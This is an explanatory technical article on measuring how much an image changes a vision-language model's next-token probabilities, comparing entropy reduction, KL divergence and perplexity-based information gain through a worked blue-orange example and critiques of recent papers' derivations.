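# Measuring how much an image changes a language model's answer: information gain, probability differences and KL divergence

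## Word probabilities with and without the image

A vision-language model is a language model that takes an image or video as well as text and produces text. It can sometimes answer a question about an image correctly without using the image, because the wording of the question and patterns in its training text are enough. *Visual dependency* is the degree to which the model's output depends on the image. One family of methods measures it by running the model twice on the same question, once with the image and once with a stand-in for "no image", and calculating how much the next-word probabilities differ.

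Researchers compare a model's word probabilities with and without the image in several ways. Some subtract one probability from the other, some use information gain (a term with more than one meaning), and some compute the KL divergence, which compares the two sets of probabilities over the whole vocabulary. These methods can give different estimates of how much the image mattered.

### Why a correct answer proves little

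Mesa-Cucalon, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?*, give the example of a model that may answer "yellow" when the bananas in the picture are plainly another colour. The same habit would produce a correct answer if the bananas were yellow. It reflects the *language prior*, which is what the model would answer from the text alone. Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues treat this prior as a probability distribution over answers, and *Residual Decoding* (2026) defines it in the same way for whole sequences of words. A prior can come from the sentence as well as from general knowledge. In *When Words Speak Louder than Images*, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) use the caption "Some women are playing __ on the beach", which suggests "volleyball", but in their photograph the women are playing soccer and the men have the volleyball.

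Different models have different priors. Ma, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing is Believing*, compared the no-image answers of six models and found agreement below 80%. They also tested models without images on existing benchmarks whose pictures deliberately contradict common expectations. Models should fail these questions without the picture, but they still got over 15% right. Some of these answers were lucky guesses, some came from questions that hinted at the answer ("what is unusual in this image?"), and some were right because the unexpected answer happened to be the model's prior.

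On ordinary benchmarks the share can be much larger. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) removed the images from six widely used tests and found that four leading models of 2025 kept, on average, 70 to 80% of their accuracy. That ratio isn't adjusted for guessing. If a model scores 80% on a four-option test with the image, random guessing alone would achieve 31% of that score. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) drew items from ten benchmarks that offered between two and five options, so random guessing would score between 20% and 50%, depending on the number of options. The study cut every item to two options to make the scores comparable.

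The most useful case here is one in which the images stay but lose most of their content. *Seeing without Looking* (Lan, Walter and colleagues, 2026) mainly uses POPE, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in a picture, designed to catch models that report objects that are not there. Before a picture reaches the language model, an encoder turns it into a series of vectors called image tokens. Lan and colleagues deleted a random share of these tokens and retested the models on 300 POPE questions. With 75% of the tokens gone, the accuracy of Qwen3-VL-4B and LLaVA-1.5-7B dropped by only about 3%. Two larger models showed no steady decline, and did slightly better than normal with a quarter of the tokens missing.

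The models did use the pictures. When Lan and colleagues swapped each picture for a plain black one, accuracy on POPE fell to between 0.50 and 0.57, about chance, for all seven models in that experiment. They point out that the encoder mixes information between regions of the picture before the deletion, so the surviving tokens may carry much of what the lost ones held.

The models could have reached chance by mostly answering "no", which was the right answer to 151 of the 300 questions. In a version of the test that also allowed "unknown", six of the seven models almost never answered "yes" to a black picture. A correct "no" given without a photograph looks the same as one based on a photograph.

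The probabilities behind the answers were more sensitive to the image than the answers themselves. For questions whose correct answer was "yes", Lan and colleagues blacked out the object in question and left the rest of the image unchanged. The models still answered "yes" in 67 to 94% of cases. Some of those answers may be reasonable inferences, since the object's outline and surroundings were still visible. But the mean probability of "yes" fell from 0.93 to 0.77, and the probability of "no" rose relative to "yes" in 86% of cases. Much of this shift did not affect accuracy, which changes only when the preferred answer changes.

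A model's explanation also doesn't show whether it used the image. Asadi and colleagues found that models confidently describe images nobody supplied, and that these descriptions look just like descriptions of real images. They suggest comparing the distribution of a model's responses with and without the image. *Mirage Probes* (2026) similarly compares responses to the same question with and without the image, because the with-image response alone cannot reveal this behaviour.

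### From a picture and a question to a word

A vision-language model builds its answer one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it takes in the image tokens, the question and whatever it has produced so far, and computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. A decoding rule then picks one token. The simplest rule, greedy decoding, takes the most probable. The chosen token joins the text, and the computation runs again for the next one. Writing $v$ for the image, $x$ for the question and $y_{<t}$ for the answer before step $t$, the model computes

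$$p(y_t \mid v, x, y_{<t})$$

for every candidate $y_t$. There are a great many candidates. Cho and Kim (2025), in *Revisit What You See*, give the vocabulary of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, as 151,665 tokens.

The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If an answer has two tokens, with probabilities 0.9 and 0.5, its probability is 0.45. For a paragraph the product becomes very small, so researchers usually work with logarithms, which turn products into sums. The natural logarithms of 0.9 and 0.5 are −0.105 and −0.693, which add up to −0.799, the logarithm of 0.45. A *log-probability* is 0 for a token that is certain and negative for anything else, and it falls without limit as the probability approaches zero. A probability of 0.05 gives −2.996, and 0.001 gives −6.908.

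Dropping the minus sign from a token's log probability gives a measure of surprise, which is higher for less probable tokens. *Leveraging Visual Signals for Robust Token-Level Uncertainty in Vision-Language Generation* (Hoche, Brellmann and Franchi, 2026) lists it among the standard scores of how uncertain a model is about a token. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits.

### The same words under two inputs

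Suppose a model receives a photograph and answers "The orange is blue." If someone removes the photograph to measure its contribution and lets the model answer again, the new answer might begin "Oranges are usually..." Any difference between the two runs' probabilities at the fourth token would then combine the effects of the missing photograph and the different preceding text.

To avoid this, the experimenter holds the words fixed. They feed the answer from the first run back to the model with the second input and record the probabilities for the next token at each position, regardless of which token the model would have picked. Machine-learning researchers call this *teacher forcing*. Because the whole answer already exists, a single pass through the model gives the distributions at every position.

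At each step of the answer there are now two distributions to compare:

- The *with-image distribution*, P, holds the model's probabilities for every possible next token, given the real image, the question and the answer so far.
- The *reference distribution*, Q, holds the same probabilities when a *reference input* replaces the real image and everything else stays as it was.

The reference input stands in for "no image". It can be a black picture, as in the POPE experiment, or no image tokens at all, and the choice can change the result. Q is therefore only an estimate of the language prior at that point in the answer. *Residual Decoding* notes that one can also write the prior as an average over all the images that might have accompanied the text, and a single black picture may give different probabilities.

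Cho and Kim ran this comparison on 500 photographs. Qwen2.5-VL-7B wrote a caption for each, 88,706 tokens in all. They then removed the image tokens and scored the same captions again. At every token they recorded the highest probability of any object in the photograph and the highest probability of any object on their list that was not in it, and they averaged each over all the tokens. The average for the objects present was the higher of the two with the image and the lower without it. The captions were identical in both runs, so the image must account for the reversal.

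Because the words are held fixed, the model has "blue" as input after its first mention, with or without the photograph. A second mention of the colour will therefore tend to depend on the image less than the first, even though both describe the same thing in the picture.

These measures also require access to the model's probabilities, so Ma and colleagues could compute their probability-based score only for open models. For three proprietary models, GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, they counted answers instead. Among items where the no-image answer was wrong, these models gave the same wrong answer with the image in 26 to 30% of cases. This count records only whether the answer changed, so, like accuracy, it can miss shifts in probability that leave the answer the same.

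### A blue orange

In a small example, a photograph shows an orange that someone has dyed blue, and the question is "What colour is the orange?" We assume that the answer is a single token and that only three tokens have nonzero probability.

| Next token | Q (no image) | P (with image) |
|---|---|---|
| orange | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| blue | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| green | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Without the image, the model's output depends heavily on what oranges usually look like. Adding the image makes "blue" the most probable word and leaves the probability of "green" unchanged.

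The numbers are invented. The blue orange comes from Hoche and colleagues, who use it to describe the opposite outcome, where a model confidently answers "orange" despite the picture. That failure seems to be the exception for plain colour questions. In *Pixels Versus Priors*, Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2025) recoloured everyday objects, including a strawberry in blue, and asked three models with about 7 billion parameters what colour "this" object was. The models named the unusual colour in 82 to 84% of cases, and many of the errors were between similar colours, such as gold for yellow. So a P that puts most of the probability on "blue" is realistic, at least for a question this direct.

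The same recoloured pictures also show that an image can strongly affect an answer without making it correct. Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, showed five small open models the altered objects and asked what colour such a thing *usually* is. The right answer is the ordinary colour, so the picture is a distraction. Accuracy fell to between 18 and 56% because the models often reported the colour in the picture, and these wrong answers had high visual dependency.

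The *entropy* of a distribution is its average surprise, the sum of each token's surprise multiplied by its probability. We can calculate it separately for P and Q before comparing them.

$$H(P) = -\sum_{w} P(w)\,\ln P(w)$$

For P in the table, this gives 0.90 × 0.105 + 0.05 × 2.996 + 0.05 × 2.996 = 0.394 nats. Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability. With three tokens, its maximum is 1.099 nats, when each has a third, so P is fairly concentrated.

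The entropy of Q is also 0.394 nats, because Q contains the same three probabilities as P in a different order, and entropy does not depend on which word has which probability. The model is therefore as confident without the photograph as with it, but the most probable colour is different.

### One token or all, probabilities or logarithms

Reducing P and Q to a single number requires choosing which tokens to count. A *point-wise* measure uses only one token, usually the word the model produced or the correct answer. A *distributional* measure compares P and Q over all possible tokens. In the table, a point-wise measure would show a large change for "blue" but none for "green". As a compromise for multiple-choice questions, Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues keep only the tokens that stand for the answer options and rescale their probabilities to add up to 1.

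Cho and Kim provide some evidence that the tokens a model does not choose are worth examining. In their captions, they found 190 steps at which the model generated the name of an object that was not in the photograph. At 63.2% of those steps, the 50 most probable alternatives included the name of an object that was in the photograph. This is suggestive at best, since a caption about a street makes "car" a likely word with or without a picture of one. Still, a measure that uses only the chosen word would miss those alternatives.

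A measure also needs a scale for comparing the probabilities. On a plain probability scale, a rise from 0.001 to 0.051 counts the same as a rise from 0.500 to 0.550. On a logarithmic scale, which compares ratios, the first rise is much larger because it is 51-fold, while the second is only 10%. The two scales differ most for rare words. If a token goes from one in a million to one in a thousand, its probability rises by less than 0.001, but its log probability rises as much as if it had gone from one in a thousand to certainty.

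## Two meanings of information gain

In the blue-orange example, P and Q have the same entropy but favour different colours. Whether the photograph provided any information depends on what one means by "information gain", because researchers use the term for two different quantities. One is the *entropy reduction*, the amount by which the image lowers the model's uncertainty about the next token:

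$$\Delta H = H(Q) - H(P)$$

The other is the *KL divergence* of P from Q (KL stands for Kullback–Leibler), the average, under P, of the log-probability difference between P and Q:

$$D(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_{w} P(w)\,\ln\frac{P(w)}{Q(w)}$$

The photograph of the blue orange provides no information if information gain means entropy reduction (0.394 − 0.394 = 0), but a great deal if it means KL divergence (2.46 nats). In the divergence, "blue" contributes 0.90 × ln(0.90/0.05) = 2.601, "orange" contributes 0.05 × ln(0.05/0.90) = −0.145, and "green" contributes nothing because its probability did not change.

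The entropy reduction can be negative while the divergence is positive. Suppose the photograph is so badly lit that the model gives "orange" 0.30, "blue" 0.40 and "green" 0.30. The entropy of P rises to 1.089 nats, so the entropy reduction is −0.69 nats, while the divergence is 1.04 nats. The image changed the probabilities considerably and left the model less certain.

A little algebra shows what separates them:

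$$D(P\,\|\,Q) = \Delta H + \Big[-\sum_{w} P(w)\ln Q(w) \;-\; H(Q)\Big]$$

The bracket is the average surprise, under Q's probabilities, of tokens drawn from P minus that of tokens drawn from Q. For the blue orange, these averages are 2.851 and 0.394 nats, and their difference is the whole divergence. If Q gave every token the same probability, all tokens would be equally surprising, so the bracket would be zero and the two measures would agree. A language model's predictions from text alone are rarely that uniform.

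### Where the definitions came from

Kullback and Leibler introduced the divergence in *On information and sufficiency* (1951), which generalised Claude Shannon's 1948 definition of information. A later account in a Bayesian textbook, *Reference posterior distributions*, starts from the problem of telling two hypotheses apart. The logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities they give an observation measures how strongly the observation favours one over the other. Kullback and Leibler took the mean of this logarithm.

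Suppose someone knows P and Q, sees only the next word, and wants to tell whether the model received the photograph or the stand-in. When the model received the photograph, the word provides an average of 2.46 nats of evidence for it. That much evidence turns even odds into about 12 to 1 in favor of the photograph.

Lindley (1956), in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, wanted to value experiments meant to gain knowledge about the world rather than to reach a decision. The experimenter starts with a prior distribution over an unknown quantity and updates it after seeing the result. For a single result, Lindley's measure is the drop in entropy from the prior to the updated distribution. In the picture test, the unknown quantity is the next token and the result is the image, so Lindley's measure is the entropy reduction in the next-token distribution when the image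 is added. Lindley then averaged over all the results the experiment might produce, and this average is the same for both meanings of information gain.

### Averaging over images

Suppose several images could accompany the same question and partial answer, with known probabilities. Let $P_v$ be the model's next-token distribution when it receives image $v$, and let $M$ be the average of these distributions, weighted by the probability of each image. The *mutual information* between image and next token is the average amount by which learning the image reduces uncertainty about the token. It equals the entropy of $M$ minus the weighted average entropy of the $P_v$.

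If M is the reference, the average entropy reduction is the mutual information by definition. The average divergence equals the mutual information too, because averaging the bracket in the equation above over all images replaces P with M, so the bracket becomes H(M) − H(M) = 0.

Take two equally likely photographs, one of an ordinary orange and one of the blue orange:

| Next token | Ordinary orange | Blue orange | Average (M) |
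|---|---|---|---|
| orange | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.475 |
| blue | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.475 |
| green | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.050 |

The entropy of M is 0.857 nats and that of each photograph's distribution is 0.394 nats, so the mutual information is 0.46 nats. The divergence of each photograph's distribution from M is also 0.46 nats, but only because the example is symmetrical. In general, the reduction in entropy and the divergence differ for individual images and are equal only on average.

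So the mutual information cannot show which of the two is the right measure for a single image. Bezzi points out in *Quantifying the information transmitted in a single stimulus* that any weighted mixture of the two also has the same average, so there are infinitely many candidates.

Some work on images and text does use an average as its reference. *CLIP-like Model as a Foundational Density Ratio Estimator* (Uchiyama, Yanagi and colleagues, 2025) uses "Information Gain" to mean the divergence between the distribution of captions that fit one image and the distribution of captions in general. It uses CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions, and estimates the general distribution from a sample of captions. In a standard collection of captioned photographs, pictures of common scenes, such as sports, had the lowest values, and more varied material, including pictures with non-English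 content, had the highest. This is roughly what one would expect if captions for ordinary scenes are close to the average.

### Negative values and additivity

The choice between the two measures came up earlier in neuroscience. Researchers could calculate the mutual information between stimuli and a nerve cell's responses, but they also wanted to know how much a single response or stimulus contributed. The measure then in common use was the divergence. DeWeese and Meister (1999), in *How to measure the information gained from one symbol*, considered it seriously flawed because the amounts of information gained from successive observations did not add up to the total. They proposed the entropy reduction instead and proved that it is the only definition under which these amounts add up.

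The orange example shows that the divergences for two successive photographs need not add up to the divergence for both together. Suppose the model first receives the photograph of the blue orange and moves from Q to P. A second photograph then shows that the blue came from a coloured lamp, and the model returns to Q. Each step has a divergence of 2.46 nats, 4.91 in all, but the divergence for the two photographs together is zero because the model's probabilities end up unchanged. The entropy reduction is 0 for each step and 0 overall. Entropy reductions always add up, because the entropy after the first photograph is subtracted in the first reduction and added back in the second.

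This matters little for the picture test, which usually involves one image. It would matter for dividing the credit among the frames of a video or the regions of a picture. The divergence can, however, be added across the tokens of an answer. Kostal and D'Onofrio (2018), in *Coordinate invariance as a fundamental constraint on the form of stimulus-specific information*, distinguish the two senses of additivity. For a fixed stimulus, the divergence for a pair of responses equals the divergence for the first plus the average divergence for the second once the first is known. If the image is the stimulus and the tokens are the responses, the divergence for a whole answer is therefore a sum over its steps, as long as it is averaged over the answers the model might have given.

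Entropy reduction is additive over successive images, but it can be negative. Bezzi works through a model of a rat running along a track with six positions. One of its brain cells, a place cell, fires in only one position. The cell's response is perfectly predictable in the five silent positions, but its firing rate varies in the active one. If the rate varies enough, the entropy reduction for the active position is negative and ranks it as the least informative, although it is the only position where the cell fires. The divergence ranks it as the most informative. A photograph of something unusual could also rank low by entropy reduction, because it may make many words plausible that the text alone had ruled out, and so raise the entropy.

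According to Bezzi, the divergence is the only quantity that averages to the mutual information and is never negative. A user therefore can't have a score that is both additive over images and guaranteed to be non-negative.

Kostal and D'Onofrio give another reason to prefer the divergence. They modelled a nerve fibre in a cat's ear and expressed its response first as a firing frequency and then as the inverse of that frequency. Converting one into the other loses nothing, so the information gained from each sound should stay the same. The divergence did stay the same, but the entropy reduction did not. Between 40 and 60 decibels, it fell with loudness on one scale and rose on the other, so roughly the least informative sound on one scale was the most informative on the other. They proved that, within a broad class of measures, only the divergence is unaffected by such changes of scale.

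Their proof concerns continuous quantities, and tokens have no units. Renaming every token in the vocabulary would leave both measures unchanged. But a related problem arises because vocabularies often contain several tokens for one word. Suppose there are separate tokens for "blue" and "Blue", and the model always divides the probability evenly between them. This doesn't change what the model can infer from the picture, and the divergence is still 2.46 nats. But the entropy reduction goes from 0 to −0.59 nats, because the model is now unsure about capitalisation exactly when it is sure of the colour.

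### When the reference is not the average

Most tests of visual dependency do not calculate M, but take Q from a single reference input such as a black picture. The effect on the average divergence follows from splitting the logarithm in two:

$$\ln\frac{P_v(w)}{Q(w)} = \ln\frac{P_v(w)}{M(w)} + \ln\frac{M(w)}{Q(w)}$$

Averaging the first term over tokens and then over images gives the mutual information. The second term is the same for every image, so in its average the $P_v$ blend into M, and the result is the divergence of M from Q. Hence, for any fixed Q,

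$$\text{average of } D(P_v\,\|\,Q) \;=\; \text{mutual information} \;+\; D(M\,\|\,Q)$$

In the two-photograph example, a black picture might make the model answer just as it does for the ordinary orange. The divergence would then be 0 for the ordinary photograph and 2.46 nats for the blue one, averaging 1.23. The mutual information would still be 0.46 nats. The remaining 0.77, more than three fifths of the average score, would be the divergence of M from Q, which measures how much the model's average answer across the two photographs differs from its answer to the black picture.

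The extra term is never negative and has no upper limit, so on average a fixed reference can overstate the mutual information by any amount but never understate it. If the model gave "blue" a probability of 0.001 instead of 0.05 for the black picture, and "orange" the rest, the average divergence would rise to 3.06 nats, even though the model's responses to the two photographs had not changed.

In an extreme case, the extra term makes up the entire divergence. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 for every real photograph and 0.1 for a black picture. Its answers contain no information about which photograph it received, so the mutual information is zero, but the divergence is 1.76 nats for every photograph. Such a case is plausible, since the models in the black-picture experiment on POPE defaulted to "no" when the picture was black.

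With a fixed reference, the average entropy reduction also differs from the mutual information, but the error can be positive or negative. The average equals the mutual information plus H(Q) − H(M). For the two oranges, that is 0.463 + 0.394 − 0.857 = 0, although the mutual information is 0.463.

A black picture is still a legitimate reference. The divergence from that Q measures how far the answer would move if the picture went black, while the mutual information measures how much the next token depends on which of the possible pictures the model received.

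### A claimed equivalence

The difference matters for a claim by Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) in *Not All Tokens See Equally*. Their training method, Perception-Grounded Policy Optimization, scores how much each token of an answer depends on the image, using the divergence of P from Q, and gives more weight to the tokens that depend on it most. They argue that this score is mathematically equivalent to the "conditional information gain" from the image, which is the information the image provides about the next token when the question and the answer so far are known.

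Their derivation starts from conditional mutual information, defined as an average drop in entropy. They rewrite it as an average divergence between the distributions with and without the image. Then they remove the averaging, which leaves the divergence for one image at one point in the answer, and conclude that it represents "the exact bits of information contributed causally by the image".

The rewriting in the middle step is correct only if the distribution without the image is M. Ye and colleagues describe that distribution as "visually-marginalized", which would mean averaged over images, but they compute it by running the model a second time and blocking the text from attending to the image tokens. This produces a single Q, which need not equal M. By the identity above, the average score is the conditional mutual information plus the divergence of M from Q, and the derivation puts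 no bound on that divergence. The divergence also doesn't cancel when one compares tokens, because M and Q both change from one position in the answer to the next.

A model could in principle learn to produce something close to M. If its developers often withheld the image during training, the training objective would push its text-only predictions towards the average answer in the data. Whether a particular model's predictions are close to M would have to be checked by experiment, because it doesn't follow from the algebra.

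Removing the average causes a separate difficulty, which would remain even if Q were equal to M. The derivation begins with a difference of entropies. Removing the average at that step gives the entropy reduction, while removing it one line later gives the divergence. Both choices are equally valid, so the link to mutual information gives no reason to prefer the divergence for a single image. The case for preferring it must therefore rest on the other reasons Ye and colleagues give.

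M also depends on which images count as possible. In a dataset where each question comes with only one image, the text determines the image. M then equals P, so the conditional mutual information is zero even if the model relies heavily on the image. The masking score could still be large, and it would be the more useful of the two for finding tokens that depend on the image.

So the equivalence fails as stated, but the score still measures how much hiding the image from the model changes the next-token distribution. Hiding the image is an intervention, so this change can fairly be called a causal effect, but it is not, in general, the number of bits that the image provides.

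### Entropy change in use

Kewenig, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) used entropy reduction in *Attention, not scale, drives human-AI alignment in multimodal language prediction*, which compared people and models at predicting words in 100 six-second film clips. In a secondary analysis, they tested whether seeing the film made the models more certain. For each sentence, they calculated the entropy of the model's predictions from the text alone, and then with each of 15 frames from the clip. They kept the frame with the lowest entropy, subtracted its entropy from the text-only figure, and set any negative result to zero. The average reduction was 0.26 bits for FLAVA, 0.24 for BLIP and about 0.17 for a version of LLaMA with an added image component, or between 0.12 and 0.18 nats. All three models are small by current standards.

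These averages overstate the effect of a typical frame. If the frames were noise, each as likely to raise the entropy as to lower it, there would be a more than 99.99% chance that at least one of 15 independent frames lowered it. Frames from the same clip resemble one another, so the real bias is smaller, but setting negative values to zero raises the average further. Kewenig and colleagues conclude only that visual cues *can* narrow a model's predictions, which is about as much as this procedure can support. With images, the models' fit to the actual sentences improved by only 4 to 5%, which was not statistically significant, so greater certainty did not clearly bring better predictions.

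In *CPPO* (Contrastive Perception Policy Optimization), Rezaei, Gholami and colleagues (2026) share Ye and colleagues' aim of training a model on perception tokens, which report what is in the picture, separately from the tokens that reason about it. To find the perception tokens, they take an answer the model has written, damage the picture by masking 80% of it or cropping it to 30%, and measure how much the entropy rises at each token. Only tokens whose entropy rises are eligible, and by default the method keeps the top half.

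Their justification is a proposition that the rise in entropy serves as a proxy for how far a token depends on the relevant content of the image. The proof uses the fact that entropy given a picture equals entropy without it minus the mutual information between token and picture. Applying this to the original and the damaged picture and subtracting gives

$$H(\text{damaged}) - H(\text{original}) = I(\text{token};\text{original}) - I(\text{token};\text{damaged})$$

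with everything conditional on the question and the answer so far. Rezaei and colleagues then state their main assumption: for a perception token, the right-hand side is not negative. It follows that the left-hand side is not negative either.

But the two sides are equal, so the assumption just restates the conclusion in different notation. It also implies that perception tokens show no fall in entropy, whereas the method requires an inference in the other direction, from a large rise in entropy to the token being a perception token.

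The assumption is reasonable on average. Damaging a picture cannot add information about the answer, so over many pictures an ideal predictor would be at least as uncertain with the damaged versions as with the originals. But the method is applied to one picture at a time and to a real model, which may make a confident guess when the picture is damaged. If masking the blue orange made the model predict "orange" instead of "blue" with equal confidence, the entropy at that word would not change, and the method would miss the word that depends most on the picture.

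The evidence suggests that the selection is useful despite its gaps. Rezaei and colleagues had GPT5-mini extract the perceptual content from answers to four benchmarks. The selected tokens overlapped with this content considerably more than the same number of randomly chosen tokens did, though they call the test a proof of concept because GPT5-mini's extraction was imperfect. In training, they added an objective that rewards the model for responding differently to intact and damaged pictures. Applying it to every token raised a 3-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on four benchmarks from 34.7% to 35.0%, while applying it only to the selected half raised accuracy to 36.6%.

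The additional objective compares the distributions by KL divergence. It would detect the switch from "orange" to "blue", but only at tokens that have already passed the entropy test.

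## How much the image helps predict a known answer

A third quantity that researchers call information gain is the amount by which the image lowers a model's loss on an answer supplied in advance, such as the reference answer in a dataset. Unlike the entropy reduction and the KL divergence, it depends on which answer is correct.

The *cross-entropy loss* of a model on an answer is the average surprise of the answer's tokens. For an answer $a$ with tokens $a_1, \dots, a_T$, it is

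$$L(a \mid x, v) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln p(a_t \mid v, x, a_{<t})$$

Training a language model mostly means lowering this number over a huge amount of text. *Perplexity* is the exponential of the loss. If a model gives every correct token a probability of 1/20, its perplexity is 20, as if it were picking at random from 20 tokens at each step.

The gain is the loss with the reference input minus the loss with the image. Writing $P_t$ and $Q_t$ for the with-image and reference distributions at step $t$, we get

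$$\text{gain} = \ln\frac{\text{perplexity without the image}}{\text{perplexity with the image}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[\ln P_t(a_t) - \ln Q_t(a_t)\big]$$

This measure is the difference in log-probability with and without the image, averaged over the tokens of the given answer. In the blue orange example, where the correct answer is "blue", the photograph lowers the loss from 2.996 to 0.105 nats, a gain of 2.89 nats, and the perplexity from 20 to 1.11. The measure is point-wise, so the calculation does not use the probabilities of "orange" and "green".

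The gain would be −2.89 nats if "orange" were the correct answer and 0 if "green" were. Weighting the three gains by the model's probabilities P gives 0.90 × 2.89 − 0.05 × 2.89 + 0.05 × 0 = 2.46 nats, which is the KL divergence. The divergence is therefore the expected gain if the correct answer were distributed according to P.

### When the image misleads

In general the truth is some other distribution. Let $R$ be the distribution of correct answers at one step, which may include several if people would answer differently. We can write $\ln(P/Q)$ as $\ln(R/Q) - \ln(R/P)$ and average each part under $R$:

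$$\sum_w R(w)\ln\frac{P(w)}{Q(w)} = D(R\,\|\,Q) - D(R\,\|\,P)$$

The expected gain is the divergence of the truth from Q minus the divergence of the truth from P. It measures how much closer the image brings the model to the truth, and it is negative when the image moves the model further away.

Suppose the model is shown the blue orange but asked what colour oranges *usually* are, and its probabilities are the same as before. The right answer is now "orange", so the gain is −2.89 nats, while the divergence is still 2.46. Lietzow and colleagues' models often made this mistake of answering with the colour in the image. Together, a large divergence and a negative gain indicate that the image had a strong, harmful effect.

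Over a whole dataset, the average gain equals the mutual information between image and correct answer only if the model predicts as well as possible both with and without the image. In a dataset where the ordinary orange and the blue one are equally common, and the correct answers are "orange" and "blue", the mutual information is 0.69 nats, because the image settles which of two equally likely answers is correct. But the gains are 0 for the ordinary orange and 2.89 for the blue one, an average of 1.45. This average is too high because the model predicts poorly without the image, giving "orange" a probability of 0.90 when only half of the oranges in this dataset are orange. Poor predictions with the image would instead lower the average gain.

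### Earlier uses in eye tracking and translation

The formula predates today's vision-language models. Kümmerer, Wallis and Bethge (2014), in *How close are we to understanding image-based saliency?*, used it to evaluate models that predict where people look in a picture. Each model assigns a probability to every location, and the models were tested on *fixations*, the points where people's eyes came to rest. The baseline was the distribution of fixations on all the other pictures, which captures general habits such as looking near the centre. Information gain was the average log probability of the observed fixations under the model minus their average log probability under the baseline.

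Kümmerer and colleagues derived the same difference between two divergences and conceded in a footnote that "information gain" strictly refers to a prior and a posterior. They estimated the largest possible gain at 1.20 bits per fixation, using other people's fixations on the same picture as the predictor. The best model achieved 34% of it. One advantage they saw in this measure is that it requires only an average over observed fixations, not an estimate of the true distribution. Similarly, one reference answer per question is enough for a vision-language model.

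Bylinskii, Judd and colleagues (2016), in *What do different evaluation metrics tell us about saliency models?*, sorted eight such measures into those that use individual fixations, such as information gain, and those that use the whole distribution of fixations, such as KL divergence. This resembles the division between point-wise and distributional measures. Their results also show a weakness of the logarithm, which heavily penalises a prediction for giving a near-zero probability to something that happens. A prediction made from one person's fixations beat the centre-only baseline on five of the seven other measures, but its information gain was −8.49 bits per fixation. One person looks at only a few places, so the prediction gave almost no probability to some places where other people looked. Similarly, a single correct word with a probability near zero can dominate a language model's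 average.

Bugliarello, Mielke and colleagues (2020) used a similar measure for machine translation in *It's Easier to Translate out of English than into it*. Their measure, cross-mutual information, is a language model's loss on a sentence minus the loss of a translation model that also receives the source sentence. It averaged 102.1 bits per sentence for translation out of English into 20 European languages and 96.9 bits for translation into English. True mutual information would be the same in both directions, so the difference comes from the models. Bugliarello and colleagues also pointed out that the language model's predictions need not equal any average of the translation model's predictions over source sentences. This is the same gap between Q and M that undermines Ye and colleagues' claimed equivalence.

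Fernandes, Yin and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Increasing Context Usage in Context-Aware Machine Translation*, adapted the measure to test whether translation models use the preceding sentences. In "The Church is merciful. It always welcomes the misguided lamb", "it" should be translated into German as the feminine *sie*, because the German word for church is feminine, and only the first sentence shows that "it" is the church. Their *conditional cross-mutual information* is the loss on a reference translation without the context minus the loss with it, averaged over a test set. They trained a single model to translate both with and without context, because a difference between two models could come from their architecture or training.

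The measure was checked against cases where the model preferred the correct translation only with the context. The correlation between the gain and these cases was about 0.37 for German pronouns, 0.32 for French pronouns and 0.21 for consistent word choice in French. These correlations are partly weak because the check only detects a change of preferred answer, while the gain also reflects smaller shifts. *When Does Translation Require Context?* (2021) extended the measure from whole test sets to single sentences and words.

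### Choosing what to train on

The same difference can help developers choose training data for vision-language models. If a model can predict an answer equally well without the image, training on that answer may teach it little about using images. In *Adapt-∞*, Maharana, Yoon and colleagues (2024) divided the perplexity of a training example without its image by the perplexity with it, and called the ratio the image grounding score. For the blue orange, the ratio is 18, and its natural logarithm is the gain of 2.89 nats.

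Lee and Hwang (2026), in *Focusing Where Vision Matters*, use the logarithm of this ratio and call it Visual Information Gain (VIG):

$$\text{VIG} = \ln\frac{\text{perplexity}(a \mid x, \text{blurred } v)}{\text{perplexity}(a \mid x, v)}$$

Their reference input is a copy of the picture under a blur strong enough to remove its recognisable content.

Most of Lee and Hwang's experiments use LLaVA-1.5, an open model with an image encoder, a language model and an adapter that connects the two. It is trained in two stages. Pre-training updates only the adapter, using captioned pictures. Instruction tuning also updates the language model, using questions and answers about pictures. Lee and Hwang compute VIG between the two stages. By then the model has learned the basics of how pictures correspond to words, without which a picture could hardly help it predict an answer, but it hasn't yet trained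 on the answers it is scoring. The drawback is that the scores describe a partly trained model.

VIG was tested by changing the picture and keeping the text the same. For the answer "A white cat sitting on the floor next to his bowl", VIG was 0.923 with the matching photograph, 0.409 with a photograph of a cat that wasn't white, and −0.520 with a photograph of a dog. Within answers, words for colours, postures and actions had the highest values, such as "black" (6.08), "lying" (5.99) and "flying" (5.73). A value of 6.08 nats means the picture made the word about 440 times more probable. "The" and "a" had values of about 0.03.

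Lee and Hwang's comparison of benchmarks is harder to interpret. VIG was mostly positive for image captions, centred near zero for POPE, and mostly negative for GQA and SQA, two question-answering benchmarks. Lee and Hwang take this to mean that GQA and SQA depend more on text. But a question that the text alone can answer should have a VIG of about zero, and a negative value means that the picture made the correct answer less probable. POPE's values centre near zero even though its questions clearly need a picture, since accuracy fell to about chance when Lan and colleagues replaced the pictures with black images. A likely reason is that the scoring model had so far trained only on captions and was not yet good at answering questions. A low VIG can therefore mean either that a question doesn't need the picture or that the model can't use it.

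Lee and Hwang rank the training examples by VIG and keep the top 70%. The lowest VIG in this group is the threshold for individual tokens. The model still receives each full answer, but it learns only from tokens whose own VIG reaches the threshold.

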